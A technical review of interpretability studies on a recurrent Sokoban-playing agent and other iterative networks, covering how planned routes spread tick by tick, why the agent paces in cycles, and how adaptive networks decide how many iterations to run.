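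These corridors would not work for DRC(3,3). The agent has nothing to work out, because the correct move is always to keep going towards the box and the target. The route is also the same length as the straight-line distance, and most of the corridors are too long for a 10×10 board.

A more suitable level would force an early choice that depends on something far away. The agent could start next to a box that it can push in either of two directions, where neither push can be undone and only one leads to a solution. A feature some way along a winding route, such as a blocked square, would determine which push is correct. Across levels, the experimenter would move this feature further along the route while keeping the straight-line distance and the numbers of turns, traps and switches between boxes as constant as the board allows. The other three boxes could start one push from their targets,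 so that the levels still have four boxes, as in training. Because the agent starts beside the box that matters, it would not gain extra computation by walking to it. A mirror image of each level would show whether the agent was merely favouring one direction.

The agent chooses a move at every thinking step, even though the move has no effect on the game. An experimenter can therefore show it the board once, let it think for 20 steps and record the first step from which it keeps choosing the correct push. If the agent computes a wave, this number should rise linearly with the distance along the route, by at least one step for every nine squares. The board is so small that the number could take only a handful of different values. Reading the choice after each of a step's three ticks would triple the resolution, although the agent never learned to answer before the third tick.

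A second series would keep the route length fixed and add traps or switches between boxes. If thinking time rose in this series but not in the first, the link between thinking time and solution length would be a side effect of difficulty.

An easier check could use the trained agent and A\* solutions that Taufeeque and colleagues released, by calculating the longest single push or walk in each solution and testing whether it predicts thinking time better than total length or the number of switches. Running the agent without thinking steps on all eight rotations and reflections of each level would also show how much repeated attempts contribute to the link between thinking time and solution length. If the levels it first solved on a later attempt also had longer solutions, sorting levels by first success would be enough to produce a link with length.

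## How fast the plan spreads inside the Sokoban agent

A success rate shows that thinking steps help, but not how the network uses them. If a wavefront explains the benefit, the planned route inside DRC(3,3) should get longer from one tick to the next. Researchers have looked for this growth by decoding the plan from the network's internal state and by examining the weights that extend the plan.

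### Reading a planned direction at each square

A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a feature from a network's internal state. Bush and colleagues trained probes for two features of each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each feature can be up, down, left, right or never. To read a square's feature, a probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at that square. Running a probe on every square produces a map of arrows, and connected arrows form a planned route.

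The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be accurate without finding any route. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. If *P* is the share of a probe's "left" arrows that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true "left" arrows that it finds, then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A probe that always answers "never" scores 0 for all four directions. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Probes given the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, so the network, not the probe, computes the arrows.

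The network does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues used probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole state, the probes did only somewhat better than probes on the raw board. A map of arrows suits a wavefront computation, because each arrow is stored at the square it describes and the plan can be extended from there.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the internal state on levels with a short route and a long one, adding arrows for the long route and "never" marks along the short one. Edits to the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of cases for walking and 4.1% for pushing.

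Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. Changing the arrow for a box changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted any success that did not trap the box. Changing the arrows for the agent's walking had much less effect, so the plan seems to consist mainly of routes for boxes.

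### The plan improves tick by tick

Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and ran the probes after each of the 15 ticks, three per step. The average F1 score rose over the ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in their separately trained agent. They also measured plan length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes. The chains grew from one thinking step to the next and across the ticks within each step.

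Taufeeque and colleagues trained an ordinary deep network that has no memory and starts its computation from scratch at every environment step. Its plan improved from layer to layer but not from step to step. The DRC's improvement over thinking steps therefore depends on the state it carries forward.

Rising scores are still weak evidence of a wave. The F1 score measures how well the plan matches what the agent eventually does, so a bad plan scores well if the agent follows it. The score is also averaged over the board, so it doesn't show the order in which the arrows appear. The same curve could come from a network that represents the whole route weakly at first and then strengthens every part of it at once.

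Bush and colleagues show individual levels in which routes grow forward from boxes, backward from targets, and in several places during the same tick. They designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can build plans this way, but not how often it does.

### Longer corridors need more thinking steps

Bush and colleagues also ran a test on levels similar to the controlled set proposed above. Each level has a corridor with one entrance. A box and a target lie at the far end, and a second target is on the entrance square with a second box beside it. The agent starts next to the second box. Pushing it onto the entrance target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push the box out of the way instead.

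They made copies of each design with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, giving 80 levels of each length after rotations and reflections. The table shows how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them. (One sentence in the paper gives the second length as 4, but the description of the levels gives 6.)

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
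|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 3 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 6 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 9 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 12 |

This is the linear growth expected from a wavefront. The agent needs one more environment step for every four additional squares, so the plan spreads at about 1.3 squares per tick. This estimate is rough because the agent can only wait for whole steps. Any steady speed between about 2.7 and 6 squares per environment step would produce the same table, and that whole range is below the network's limit of nine.

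The agent needed two more thinking steps when the corridor lengthened from 6 to 14 squares. Straight-line distance cannot easily explain this, because it can hardly grow when the longer corridors have to bend to fit on the board. The bends may account for some of the delay. But the early choice is the same at every length, which removes most of the differences in difficulty that complicate the Boxoban results.

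In the pictured levels with 14-square corridors, the probes show that during the wait the agent at first plans to push the box onto the nearby target. Meanwhile, a planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When this path reaches the entrance, the agent changes its plan for the box.

An edit to the agent's internal state supports this explanation. On a related set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps. Bush and colleagues then added an arrow at the entrance square, pointing into the corridor, as if the path had already reached it. When made in the second layer, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to solve the levels without thinking steps. The agent apparently lacked the information that a wave from the far end would have delivered.

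### How the network extends a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced this growth to the weights of the agent they had trained for the 2024 paper. They could read the plan without probes, because in 59 of the network's 96 channels, a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. When they erased the values these channels carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

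The network builds a route for a box in several stages, which overlap in time:

1. The layers that read the board activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Filters copy this activation to the next square in the same direction. Some work forward from boxes, and others work backward from targets.
3. Weaker filters pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, which allows the route to turn.
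4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route.
5. If several directions are active at the same square, they suppress one another until the strongest remains.

If a route spreads one square per layer, it can grow by at most about three squares per tick at each end. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the actual speed as a few squares per tick. On a 20×20 level, the planned route extended 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target "within the first four steps". The picture they cite comes from the fourth tick, so "steps" probably means ticks here. If so, each front covered about two squares per tick, counting the few squares it started with. If they meant environment steps, the speed was below one square per tick. Bush and colleagues' corridor result lies between these two speeds, but it comes from a different agent and concerns a walking path.

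The network's wave can commit to a single branch at a junction because directions suppress each other, whereas a flood enters every branch at once. In the 20×20 level, the route growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight ahead, because the filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back from there along the failed branch and weakened it until the other branch could take over.

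Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by forcing the values at the second wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out, and its planned route went straight through the wall. Backtracking takes time that a flood would not need, so the number of ticks depends on both the length of the right route and the wrong branches the network tries. Ticks plotted against route length would therefore scatter widely on levels with plausible dead ends, even though the plan spreads as a front.

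### A race between two routes

Suppose a box can reach its target by two routes, and fronts grow from both ends of each route at one square per tick. The fronts meet after about 3.5 ticks on a 7-square route and about 6.5 ticks on a 13-square route. Once a route is complete, it strengthens and suppresses the other at the box. The shorter route usually wins because it is completed first, so the network does not need to store or compare lengths.

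Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Counting from the start of the level:

- At tick 2, both routes are partly visible and about equally strong at the box.
- Over the next six ticks, the filters extend the planned routes from both ends and around the corners.
- At tick 6, the downward direction wins at the box's square.
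- By tick 8, the extension is complete.

The agent chooses its first move after tick 3, before one route has suppressed the other. The downward route prevails because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the rightward channel. Speed does not decide the outcome, since the routes are equally long. In a similar level, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other.

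To separate a route's length from its finishing time, the researchers used a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They wrote both routes into the agent's internal state at the start, each stopping two squares short of the target. The longer route won. Both had the same distance left, but the longer one arrived with higher activation. When the researchers stopped the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the shorter route won.

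A stored penalty for length should have favoured the 7-square route in both cases. However, the experiment covers only one level and omits the most informative case, in which the longer route has less distance left to cover. In that case, choosing by finishing time would select a different route from choosing by total length.

The race is also relevant to whether the front leaves a mark, like a flood, or records a distance, like value iteration. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the activations record the game's penalty of 0.1 points per step, so in this respect the network is closer to a flood.

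A race may also explain why the agent sometimes overlooks a shortcut. Bush and colleagues removed a wall after planning had begun, opening a shorter route for a box. In two of the five levels they show, the agent kept its old plan. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. The search would also stop if the established route suppressed alternatives.

### Why long routes fail

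If time were the only limit, the agent could solve levels with longer routes by thinking for longer. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper with zig-zag levels of size *n*×*n*, where the agent must push boxes through a series of vertical lanes. They had replaced the network's final layers, which accept only boards of the training size, with a simple readout that works at any size. The agent solved every zig-zag level up to *n* = 15 but failed from *n* = 16 onward, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

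Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause a year later. The activation fades as the route gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the level with the wrong turning, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares, and it was still incomplete after 50 environment steps. The training boards were only 10×10, so training had never required the filters to support longer routes.

They then multiplied by 1.2 the weights that carry the internal state from layer to layer and tick to tick, which include the extension filters. Without further training, the network solved zig-zag levels up to *n* = 25 and the wrong-turning level up to 40×40. Before the change, it had solved the wrong-turning level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. The factor that worked on the 40×40 level was almost certainly 1.2. The paper's main text gives it as 1.4, but the detailed account in the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4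 stuck in a loop on a 40×40 level, with activations elsewhere changing chaotically.

A simplified calculation shows why the range is so narrow. Suppose each square passes on 85% of the activation it receives. After 15 squares, only 9% remains. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share each square passes on to 102%, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, and every signal grows, including those on wrong branches that negative values should erase. These numbers are only illustrative because the real network limits the size of its activations. Bear and colleagues faced the same problem in their maze solvers, where a state that settled too quickly would have lost signals from far away.

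The network must therefore keep a long route active while extending it. If the route fades as fast as it grows, more iterations do not help. If an experiment tested increasingly long routes, the number of thinking steps needed would rise steadily until the routes became too long for the agent to solve with any number of steps. Someone who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the network does not use a wave, rather than that its wave has a limited range.

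Fading could also slightly bias the agent against long routes. This bias was evidently too weak to matter when the 13-square route beat the 7-square one, but on larger boards it might lead the agent to favour a short route over a long one even when both had enough time to connect.

### Does the agent search?

The 2024 and 2025 papers study the same trained network, and the four people who wrote the 2025 paper also worked on the 2024 one. The two papers still reach different conclusions about whether the network searches.

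In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this, because they had found no sign of several plans at once, no mechanism for choosing between them and no link between thinking time and A\* expansions.

They had also looked for the value of each plan. A probe given a layer's whole state predicted the agent's own estimate of future reward almost perfectly. But it was probably just counting the squares the agent would step on, and probes at single squares showed no pattern that matched the values of different plans.

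Bush and colleagues call the agent's method a search-based planning procedure. As evidence that it evaluates plans, they give examples in which the network drops an unworkable route, or redirects one of two boxes it had planned to push to the same target. The edits to the internal state show that plans control the agent's behaviour, but not that the network compares them.

The 2025 paper adds two things that were missing in 2024: a level with two equal routes, where competing plans are active at the same time, and suppression between directions, which provides a way to choose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and others introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They base this on the planning process and on the activations, which they consider similar to a value function because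 targets spread positive values along a route and obstacles spread negative ones. They add that these learned values omit the training reward's penalty for each step, but consider this difference harmless.

How convincing this is depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. The network rejects routes that run into walls. Between two routes that both work, it chooses the one that connects first or arrives with higher activation. When the choice was between a 13-square and a 7-square route, this led it to choose the longer one, which would score at least 0.6 points lower. A search that compared expected rewards would have chosen the shorter route.

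The more important gap concerns how the boxes' routes fit together, which is much of what makes Sokoban difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot explain how or when the network switches from one box to another, and that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change which plan the network chooses. There is strong evidence that the network has learned a procedure for finding a single box's route, but much less that it compares whole solutions, such as different orders in which to move the boxes.

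The procedure's goal also seems to be fixed. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, so that nothing could push the boxes, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. It builds these routes because its weights make them start at boxes and targets, and these experiments don't show that it could plan towards a different goal.

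## Pacing: how the Sokoban agent makes its own thinking time

In the thinking-step experiments, a researcher decides how long the agent waits. In ordinary play, DRC(3,3) cannot wait, because its only actions are the four moves. But it sometimes walks a few squares and returns to where it started, without touching a box, before it begins to solve the level. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that the agent does it to gain time to compute.

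Pacing is puzzling because the agent loses 0.1 points per move and leaves the board unchanged. It sees the whole board from the start, so it can't be exploring. Only the network's internal state is different afterwards, because the network runs for three ticks per move. A six-move walk adds 18 ticks, or 54 layers of computation.

If the agent paced for exactly as long as its plan needed to spread, researchers could use the length of the pacing to measure how many iterations a level needs, without forcing the agent to wait. Whether it does depends on why it paces.

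### Which cycles count

A cycle is a run of moves that ends with the player and all the boxes back where they started. Not counting bumps into walls, every cycle has an even number of moves, because each step in one direction needs a step back. Cycles can overlap. For example, an agent that steps left, right, left and right returns to its first position twice and to its second position once. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore merged overlapping cycles, which left 13,702 on the medium validation levels. If the agent played all 50,000 levels in that set, it made about one merged cycle for every four levels.

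Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level, although a typical solution takes 30 moves. Extra time is most useful at this stage, because the plan has barely formed and the agent can still avoid every bad push.

Taufeeque and colleagues left out cycles that came after a level was lost. Once a box is permanently stuck, no plan can finish the level, so walking in circles can't help the agent find one. Walking in circles is also no worse for the agent than any other way of using up the remaining steps. Including these cycles could have distorted the results badly, because the agent fails about 23% of medium levels and each failure lasts 120 steps. Even if solved levels took 50 moves each, about 40% of all the agent's moves would come from levels it failed.

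The agent can also get stuck in a loop while a level is still solvable. In one training level, it pushes a box onto a target, removes that box, pushes a second box onto the same target, and keeps swapping the two. More time doesn't help in this case, so a repeated state alone doesn't show that the agent is thinking usefully.

### Waiting instead of walking

If the agent paces because it needs time, it should pace less when it gets that time another way. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it take six thinking steps at the start of each medium level, about 75% of the cycles in its first five steps afterward disappeared.

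The smaller agent, DRC(1,1), also paced at the start of levels, and extra thinking steps removed about 60% of its early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that more of its cycles were accidental. But six thinking steps give DRC(1,1) only six layers of computation, compared with 54 for DRC(3,3), so they may have removed a smaller share of cycles because they provided less computation.

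The network's blank starting state could also explain part of the 75%, if its first few moves are erratic until that state settles. Six thinking steps would then remove early cycles even if the agent didn't need a better plan.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded where the agent began a cycle of *N* moves, then replayed the level with *N* thinking steps in place of the cycle. Both versions reach the same board after the same number of environment steps, but the network's input shows the player moving in one and a still board in the other. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then made the same moves in both versions for at least 30 steps, which is long enough to finish a typical level.

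So the walking itself usually makes little difference to what the agent does next. The 60% is weaker evidence for this if a level has only one sensible solution, because the agent may then follow it after almost any interruption. Inserting thinking steps when the agent was not about to pace would give a useful baseline. Inserting fewer than *N* steps would also help, because it should change the agent's later moves more often if the agent needs the full time.

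Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the agent started another cycle soon afterwards. In the *N* steps after an *N*-move cycle, 98.8% of trajectories had no further cycle. When the agent was instead given *N* thinking steps just as a cycle was about to begin, 82.4% of trajectories had no cycle in the next *N* steps. Without the thinking steps, all of them would have had one, so waiting replaced most cycles.

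Walking looks more effective than waiting here, but the comparison is uneven. If the agent walks the same loop twice in a row, merging counts the two loops as one long cycle instead of two, which raises the 98.8% figure. Thinking steps are also unfamiliar to the network. In training, its moves changed the board unless something blocked them, but during a thinking step nothing moves, whatever action it chooses.

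### The plan before and during a cycle

The probes for box directions allow a more direct check, because they measure the plan's quality when the agent starts pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan's F1 score was 51% where cycles started and 68% elsewhere, so the agent seems to pace when its plan is poor. A cycle can't lower this score by changing the route that the probe has to predict, because it doesn't move any boxes.

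The plan also improved faster during cycles. Its F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares rather than 1.37. On medium levels, the F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and by 0.84 outside them. The comparison moves for medium levels came from the same points in time, on levels where the agent was not in a cycle, so faster improvement early in a level does not fully explain the difference.

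The faster gain may still result from the lower starting point. A plan at 51% has 49 points left to gain and improves by 0.96 points per step, while one at 68% has 32 left and improves by 0.60. Both close about 2% of the remaining gap per step, so the network may be improving its plan at the same relative speed whether or not it is pacing. Pacing would still help, because the plan can improve before the agent pushes a box.

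These averages also suggest that the agent doesn't keep pacing until its plan is good. At 0.96 points per step, a six-move cycle would raise the F1 score from 51% to about 57%, and reaching 68% would take about 18 moves. Some plans probably improve much more than average when one important route connects, but the averages don't show that the agent waits for a fixed plan quality.

### What a six-move cycle costs

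The agent loses 0.1 points per move, or 0.6 points for a six-move cycle. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so the cycle makes up for this loss if it raises the chance of solving the level by 6 percentage points (0.6/10).

Solving a level also stops the step penalties. An unsolved level runs to the 120-step limit, while a typical solution takes 30 moves, so solving it avoids about 90 penalties, worth 9 points. The required improvement then falls to about 3 percentage points (0.6/19).

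Six forced thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, which lies between these two thresholds, so pacing on every medium level might be barely worthwhile. But the agent trained on unfiltered levels, and it solves 99.3% of those without forced thinking steps. More thinking can add at most 0.7 points there, so the agent would lose reward by pacing on every level and could gain only by pacing selectively.

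Discounting strengthens the case for selectivity. During training, each step of delay reduces the value of a future reward by 3%, so a cycle also lowers the value of the finishing bonus. The table omits the points for individual boxes.

| Outcome | Total reward | Total reward with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in 30 moves | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Solved in 36 moves, including six of pacing | 6.4 | 1.1 |
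| Not solved within 120 steps | −12.0 | −3.2 |

Suppose the agent would solve 77% of a group of levels without pacing. To break even, pacing would have to raise this to about 79% with undiscounted rewards and about 92% with discounted rewards.

The last row is the same with or without pacing because a lost level always lasts 120 steps. Pacing therefore does almost no harm on levels the agent would have lost anyway. If pacing works as well as six thinking steps did on medium levels (turning about 29% of failures into successes and about 3% of successes into failures), it is worthwhile when the agent's chance of failing is above about 17%, or about 44% with discounting. These thresholds would be lower on levels where thinking also shortens the solution.

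An agent that responded to these incentives would pace on levels it was likely to fail and start the others immediately. The poor plans at the start of cycles fit this pattern, since a poor plan suggests that the agent may fail. But the calculation shows only that selective pacing could benefit the agent, not that this benefit is why it paces.

### A cheaper way to wait

A general theory suggests that pacing might disappear with enough training. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study agents that can take a *thought action*, which changes their internal state but not the outside world, and earns no reward. They prove that an optimal agent never takes one, because it could immediately do whatever it would have done after thinking and collect the same rewards sooner.

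Thought actions can still appear during training. An update adds one only if the agent would get more reward by continuing its current behaviour from the internal state that the thought leads to. In effect, the agent switches to a better way of acting that it has already learned. Further training can then teach it to act that way without the thought.

This proof assumes that an agent can learn to choose the best action immediately in any situation. DRC(3,3) has only nine layers of computation before each move, which may be too few to find a move that it would find a few steps later. Pacing could therefore remain worthwhile however long the agent trains.

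Hanna and Corrado also assume that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, an agent might keep thinking just to postpone a penalty. A Sokoban agent can't postpone penalties by pacing, because it loses the usual 0.1 points for every move in a cycle.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained agents with an additional "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The agents used it where they would otherwise have moved in cycles. This is strong evidence that cycles are useful for the time they take, since doing nothing gives the agent only time.

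However, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%. If reducing the penalty for doing nothing had only let the agents think longer, they should have solved at least as many levels. The smaller penalty may have made training harder or weakened the incentive to play. In the extreme case where doing nothing has no penalty, an agent that stands still for the whole level loses nothing, while one that tries and fails loses up to 12 points in penalties. Agents might then wait because they expect to fail rather than because they are planning. Comparing how their plans change while they wait on solved and unsolved levels would help distinguish these two reasons for waiting.

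### Deliberate delay, indecision or accident

Pacing could be a strategy the agent learned because delay helps it solve levels. It could also be indecision, where the agent sets off before its plan is settled, changes the plan on the way and walks back. Training might leave this habit in place because the extra time happens to help. Some cycles could also be mistakes.

Mistakes can't account for most of the cycles. Random mistakes would be spread throughout a level and would not become much rarer after six thinking steps. The 25% of early cycles that remain could be mistakes, but some may come from levels where six steps were not enough.

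Taufeeque and colleagues also compare DRC(3,3) with their memoryless ResNet, which had the same amount of training but almost never walks in cycles. They argue that training is therefore long enough to remove seriously harmful cycles, and probably moderately harmful ones too.

The ResNet is a poor control for mistakes, though, because cycles harm it much more. When it returns to an earlier position, its internal state is the same as before, so if it always takes its preferred move, it will repeat the loop until time runs out. A six-move detour lowers DRC(3,3)'s score by 0.6 points, but a similar detour could make the ResNet fail the level. According to the appendix, the ResNet can't pace, which is right in the sense that it can't use a cycle to continue a computation. Its lack of cycles shows that training removes fatal loops, but not that training would remove loops with only a small penalty.

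Cycles probably reduce DRC(3,3)'s reward very little on the levels it trained on. If a lost level earns about −10 points in total, the average rewards on unfiltered levels work out to about 33 moves per solved level for DRC(3,3) and almost the same for the ResNet. DRC(3,3) may offset some of its pacing by taking shorter routes, but pacing can't be adding many moves per level. Training would then put little pressure on the network to stop pacing, even if pacing had no benefit.

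The agent's indecision is clearest in a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built with one box and two equally good routes to it. The agent walked three squares along the right-hand route, turned round, walked back and took the left-hand route, so the six-move cycle gained nothing. When the researchers wrote arrows for one of the routes into the network's internal state on the first step, the agent followed that route without turning back.

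This can happen because the agent may have to move before one of two competing routes has suppressed the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the connections that cause this suppression had formed after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total, and then only grew stronger. Indecision in the finished agent is therefore not a sign that this mechanism had too little time to develop.

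A probe trained to detect from the network's internal state whether the agent was in a cycle largely failed, with an F1 score of 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. Pacing could still be a deliberate strategy without such a representation, since the agent could learn to step away from the boxes whenever its plan is weak.

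The training data also makes this result less informative than it looks. The researchers left out the first five steps of every level because the plan is still forming then, but most cycles begin in those steps. The probe therefore trained mainly on later cycles, which may have other causes. Training it on the opening steps would be a fairer test.

The corridor experiment by Bush and colleagues counts against the idea that the agent reliably paces when it needs time. In the longer corridors, their agent could presumably have gained the time it needed by stepping away from the box and back. Instead it pushed the box onto the nearby target and lost. Its plan was wrong but definite, so nothing made it hesitate. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different agent, which also did not pace enough on the 6.87% of medium levels that it solved only with forced thinking steps.

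The best explanation for these results is that the agent paces because it is undecided, and training did not remove that indecision. This accounts for the weak plans at the start of cycles, the effect of thinking steps, the useless cycle between two equal routes and the failure to pause in the corridor. Training may also have encouraged pacing on levels where delay helps, so some of it could be closer to a strategy. The experiment with the "do nothing" action shows that agents can learn to wait when delay helps, but it does not show that DRC(3,3) learned to walk in circles for that reason.

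The agent's plan for its own movement could help show whether a cycle is indecision or deliberate delay. If the agent sets off with a route to a box and that route changes during the walk, the cycle is indecision. If the plan already includes the return, or contains no route to a box, the agent is more likely to be cycling in order to delay. The probes for agent direction are less accurate than those for boxes, but they could classify the clearest cases.

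### Does the agent pace more on longer levels?

No one appears to have measured whether pacing increases with solution length. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque et al.) states that the agent paces on harder levels, but its evidence covers only when cycles occur and whether thinking steps replace them. Its finding about longer solutions concerns forced thinking steps, not pacing.

The theory only loosely suggests a link between pacing and route length. In an example with a row of ten squares, Hanna and Corrado start with an agent that walks away from the goal in one internal state and towards it in the other. After one round of training, the agent thinks before walking, by switching to the better state. After four rounds, it does this only further from the goal, and after ten rounds it no longer does it at all. Thinking persists through more training on longer routes because training improves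 the squares nearest the goal first. But one switch is enough at any distance, so the example doesn't predict longer pacing on longer routes.

A wavefront doesn't guarantee a simple link between pacing and solution length either, because the agent also computes while it walks. If two levels have equally long solutions, the one with the nearer first box could need more pacing. The agent would also have to recognize that it needed more time, which it failed to do in the corridors.

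Pacing is a coarse measure at best, because the shortest ordinary cycle takes two moves. At the speed Bush and colleagues found, the plan can spread about eight squares in two moves, the full width of the playable area.

As with thinking steps, a fair measurement would count every step before the first push that the agent can't undo. The experimenter could compare this total with the length of the route that determines whether that push is safe. The comparison should include only cycles before the first push, since longer levels give the agent more chances to make a cycle by accident. Levels that the agent loses should stay in the count up to the losing push, because dropping them would remove the cases where the agent should have paced but did not.

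## Networks that decide how many iterations to run

An agent that paces controls its thinking time only indirectly. Some newer networks have an explicit stopping rule, so they produce an iteration count for each input, which researchers can compare with that input's difficulty. The meaning of the count depends on the stopping rule.

### A halting score for mazes

In 2023, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, trained recurrent convolutional networks that choose when to stop. They used adaptive computation time, a method that Graves published in 2016. At each iteration *t*, the network produces a halting score *p*ₜ between 0 and 1. The run stops at the first iteration for which

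*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is a small constant. With scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the run stops at the fourth iteration. The output layers then read an average of all the internal states so far, weighted by their scores. An extra term in the training loss, the *ponder cost*, rewards the network for stopping early.

The training set mixed 9×9 and 15×15 mazes. The best network was LocRNN, whose design imitates circuits in the visual cortex. It solved 98.4% of new mazes from the same mixture, 87% of 19×19 mazes and 50% of 25×25 mazes. On the two larger sizes, the number of iterations it ran on a maze correlated strongly with the length of that maze's solution.

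This comes closer than the DT-Net studies to a plot of iterations against route length, but it records when the network stopped, not when its answer became correct. Half of the answers on 25×25 mazes were wrong, and those runs still have a stopping point. The test mazes also came in two sizes, so the comparison did not hold maze size fixed.

In a second task, PathFinder, the network decides whether two dots lie on the same dashed curve. LocRNN's activity spread along the curves from both dots, apparently to check whether the two fronts met. The network typically stopped after 4 to 6 iterations on curves of 9 segments and took up to 9 iterations on curves of 24. This behaviour hints at a wave mechanism, although the network's 9×9 filters could spread activity a long way in each iteration.

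Veerabadran and colleagues also tried stopping a different network once the change in its internal state fell below a tenth of the initial change. This network solved 50% of the 19×19 mazes and 21% of the 25×25 ones. They suspect that this kind of rule can stop too soon, because a maze solver's early output is often very stable but wrong, marking every pixel as off the route.

### Looped Actor

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, applied a stability rule to an agent that plays Boxoban. Their agent is a looped transformer, and each application of its repeated block is a loop. It stores a list of numbers for each square of the board. In each loop:

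1. A convolution mixes information between neighbouring squares.
2. Two transformer layers update every square. Their attention step lets any square read directly from any other.
3. The agent mixes the original board back into the result, much as recall does in DT-Net.

After each loop, the output layers give a probability for every possible action. If *p*ₗ(*a*) is the probability of action *a* after loop *l*, the agent stops at the first loop for which

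Σ *p*ₗ₋₁(*a*) ln[*p*ₗ₋₁(*a*)/*p*ₗ(*a*)] < 0.001,

where the sum runs over the actions. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. The agent runs at least 2 loops and at most 16. Nothing in its training directly rewards stopping early.

Looped Actor has no memory between moves, so it works out each move from scratch. With half a million weights, it solved about twice as many Boxoban levels as a transformer with 16 separate copies of the block, and it also beat a DRC(3,3) without memory between moves. A transformer that applied the block only once learned almost nothing. On 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, where planning matters less, Looped Actor averaged 69.7% and the 16-block transformer 68.5%.

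More than 95% of the adaptive agent's runs stopped before loop 16. Versions trained with exactly 16 loops did equally well, but stopping early gave the adaptive agent a speedup of over 60%. Versions trained with exactly 4 or 8 loops solved substantially fewer levels. The adaptive agent often averages fewer than 8 loops, but some positions need 12 or 14, and in Sokoban one bad push can lose the level.

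Rusch and colleagues also prove that for some families of decision problems, an adaptive policy can use far less computation than any equally good policy with a fixed running time. In their construction, hard cases are rare, but a fixed policy has to run as long on the easy cases as on the hard ones. The theorem explains why varying the number of iterations can save computation, but not what that number measures in a trained agent.

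### A quarter of a loop per push

For each position, Rusch and colleagues compared the number of loops with the number of pushes still needed to finish the level. In solved episodes, the average number of loops rose almost without interruption, from 6 with 1 push remaining to just over 10 with 19 remaining, or roughly a quarter of a loop per additional push.

It is tempting to read this as a wave that advances four squares per loop. But at least three quite different computations would add about the same number of loops:

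- A wave that follows the whole solution at four squares per loop needs 4.5 more loops for 18 more pushes.
- A wave that moves one square per loop but handles all the boxes in parallel needs about 4 more. If four boxes share 19 pushes evenly, the longest route is 5 pushes, compared with 1 when a single push remains.
- A doubling method needs log₂ 19, or about 4.2 more.

A steady rise alone fits both doubling and a straight line, but the shape of the curve could help to tell them apart. Doubling would complete half of its rise by about 4 remaining pushes, while a straight line would reach that point only at 10.

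None of these is necessarily right, because attention connects distant squares in a single pass. The convolution would let the agent learn a wave, but information doesn't have to travel square by square, as it mostly must in DRC(3,3), where the filters are local.

The number of pushes remaining is also a poor measure of distance because it leaves out walking, so a position with one push remaining may have the player on the far side of the board. Positions with few pushes remaining also usually have most boxes on their targets, which leaves fewer choices to weigh. Comparing positions with the same number of unplaced boxes would show how much of the rise comes from this difference in choices.

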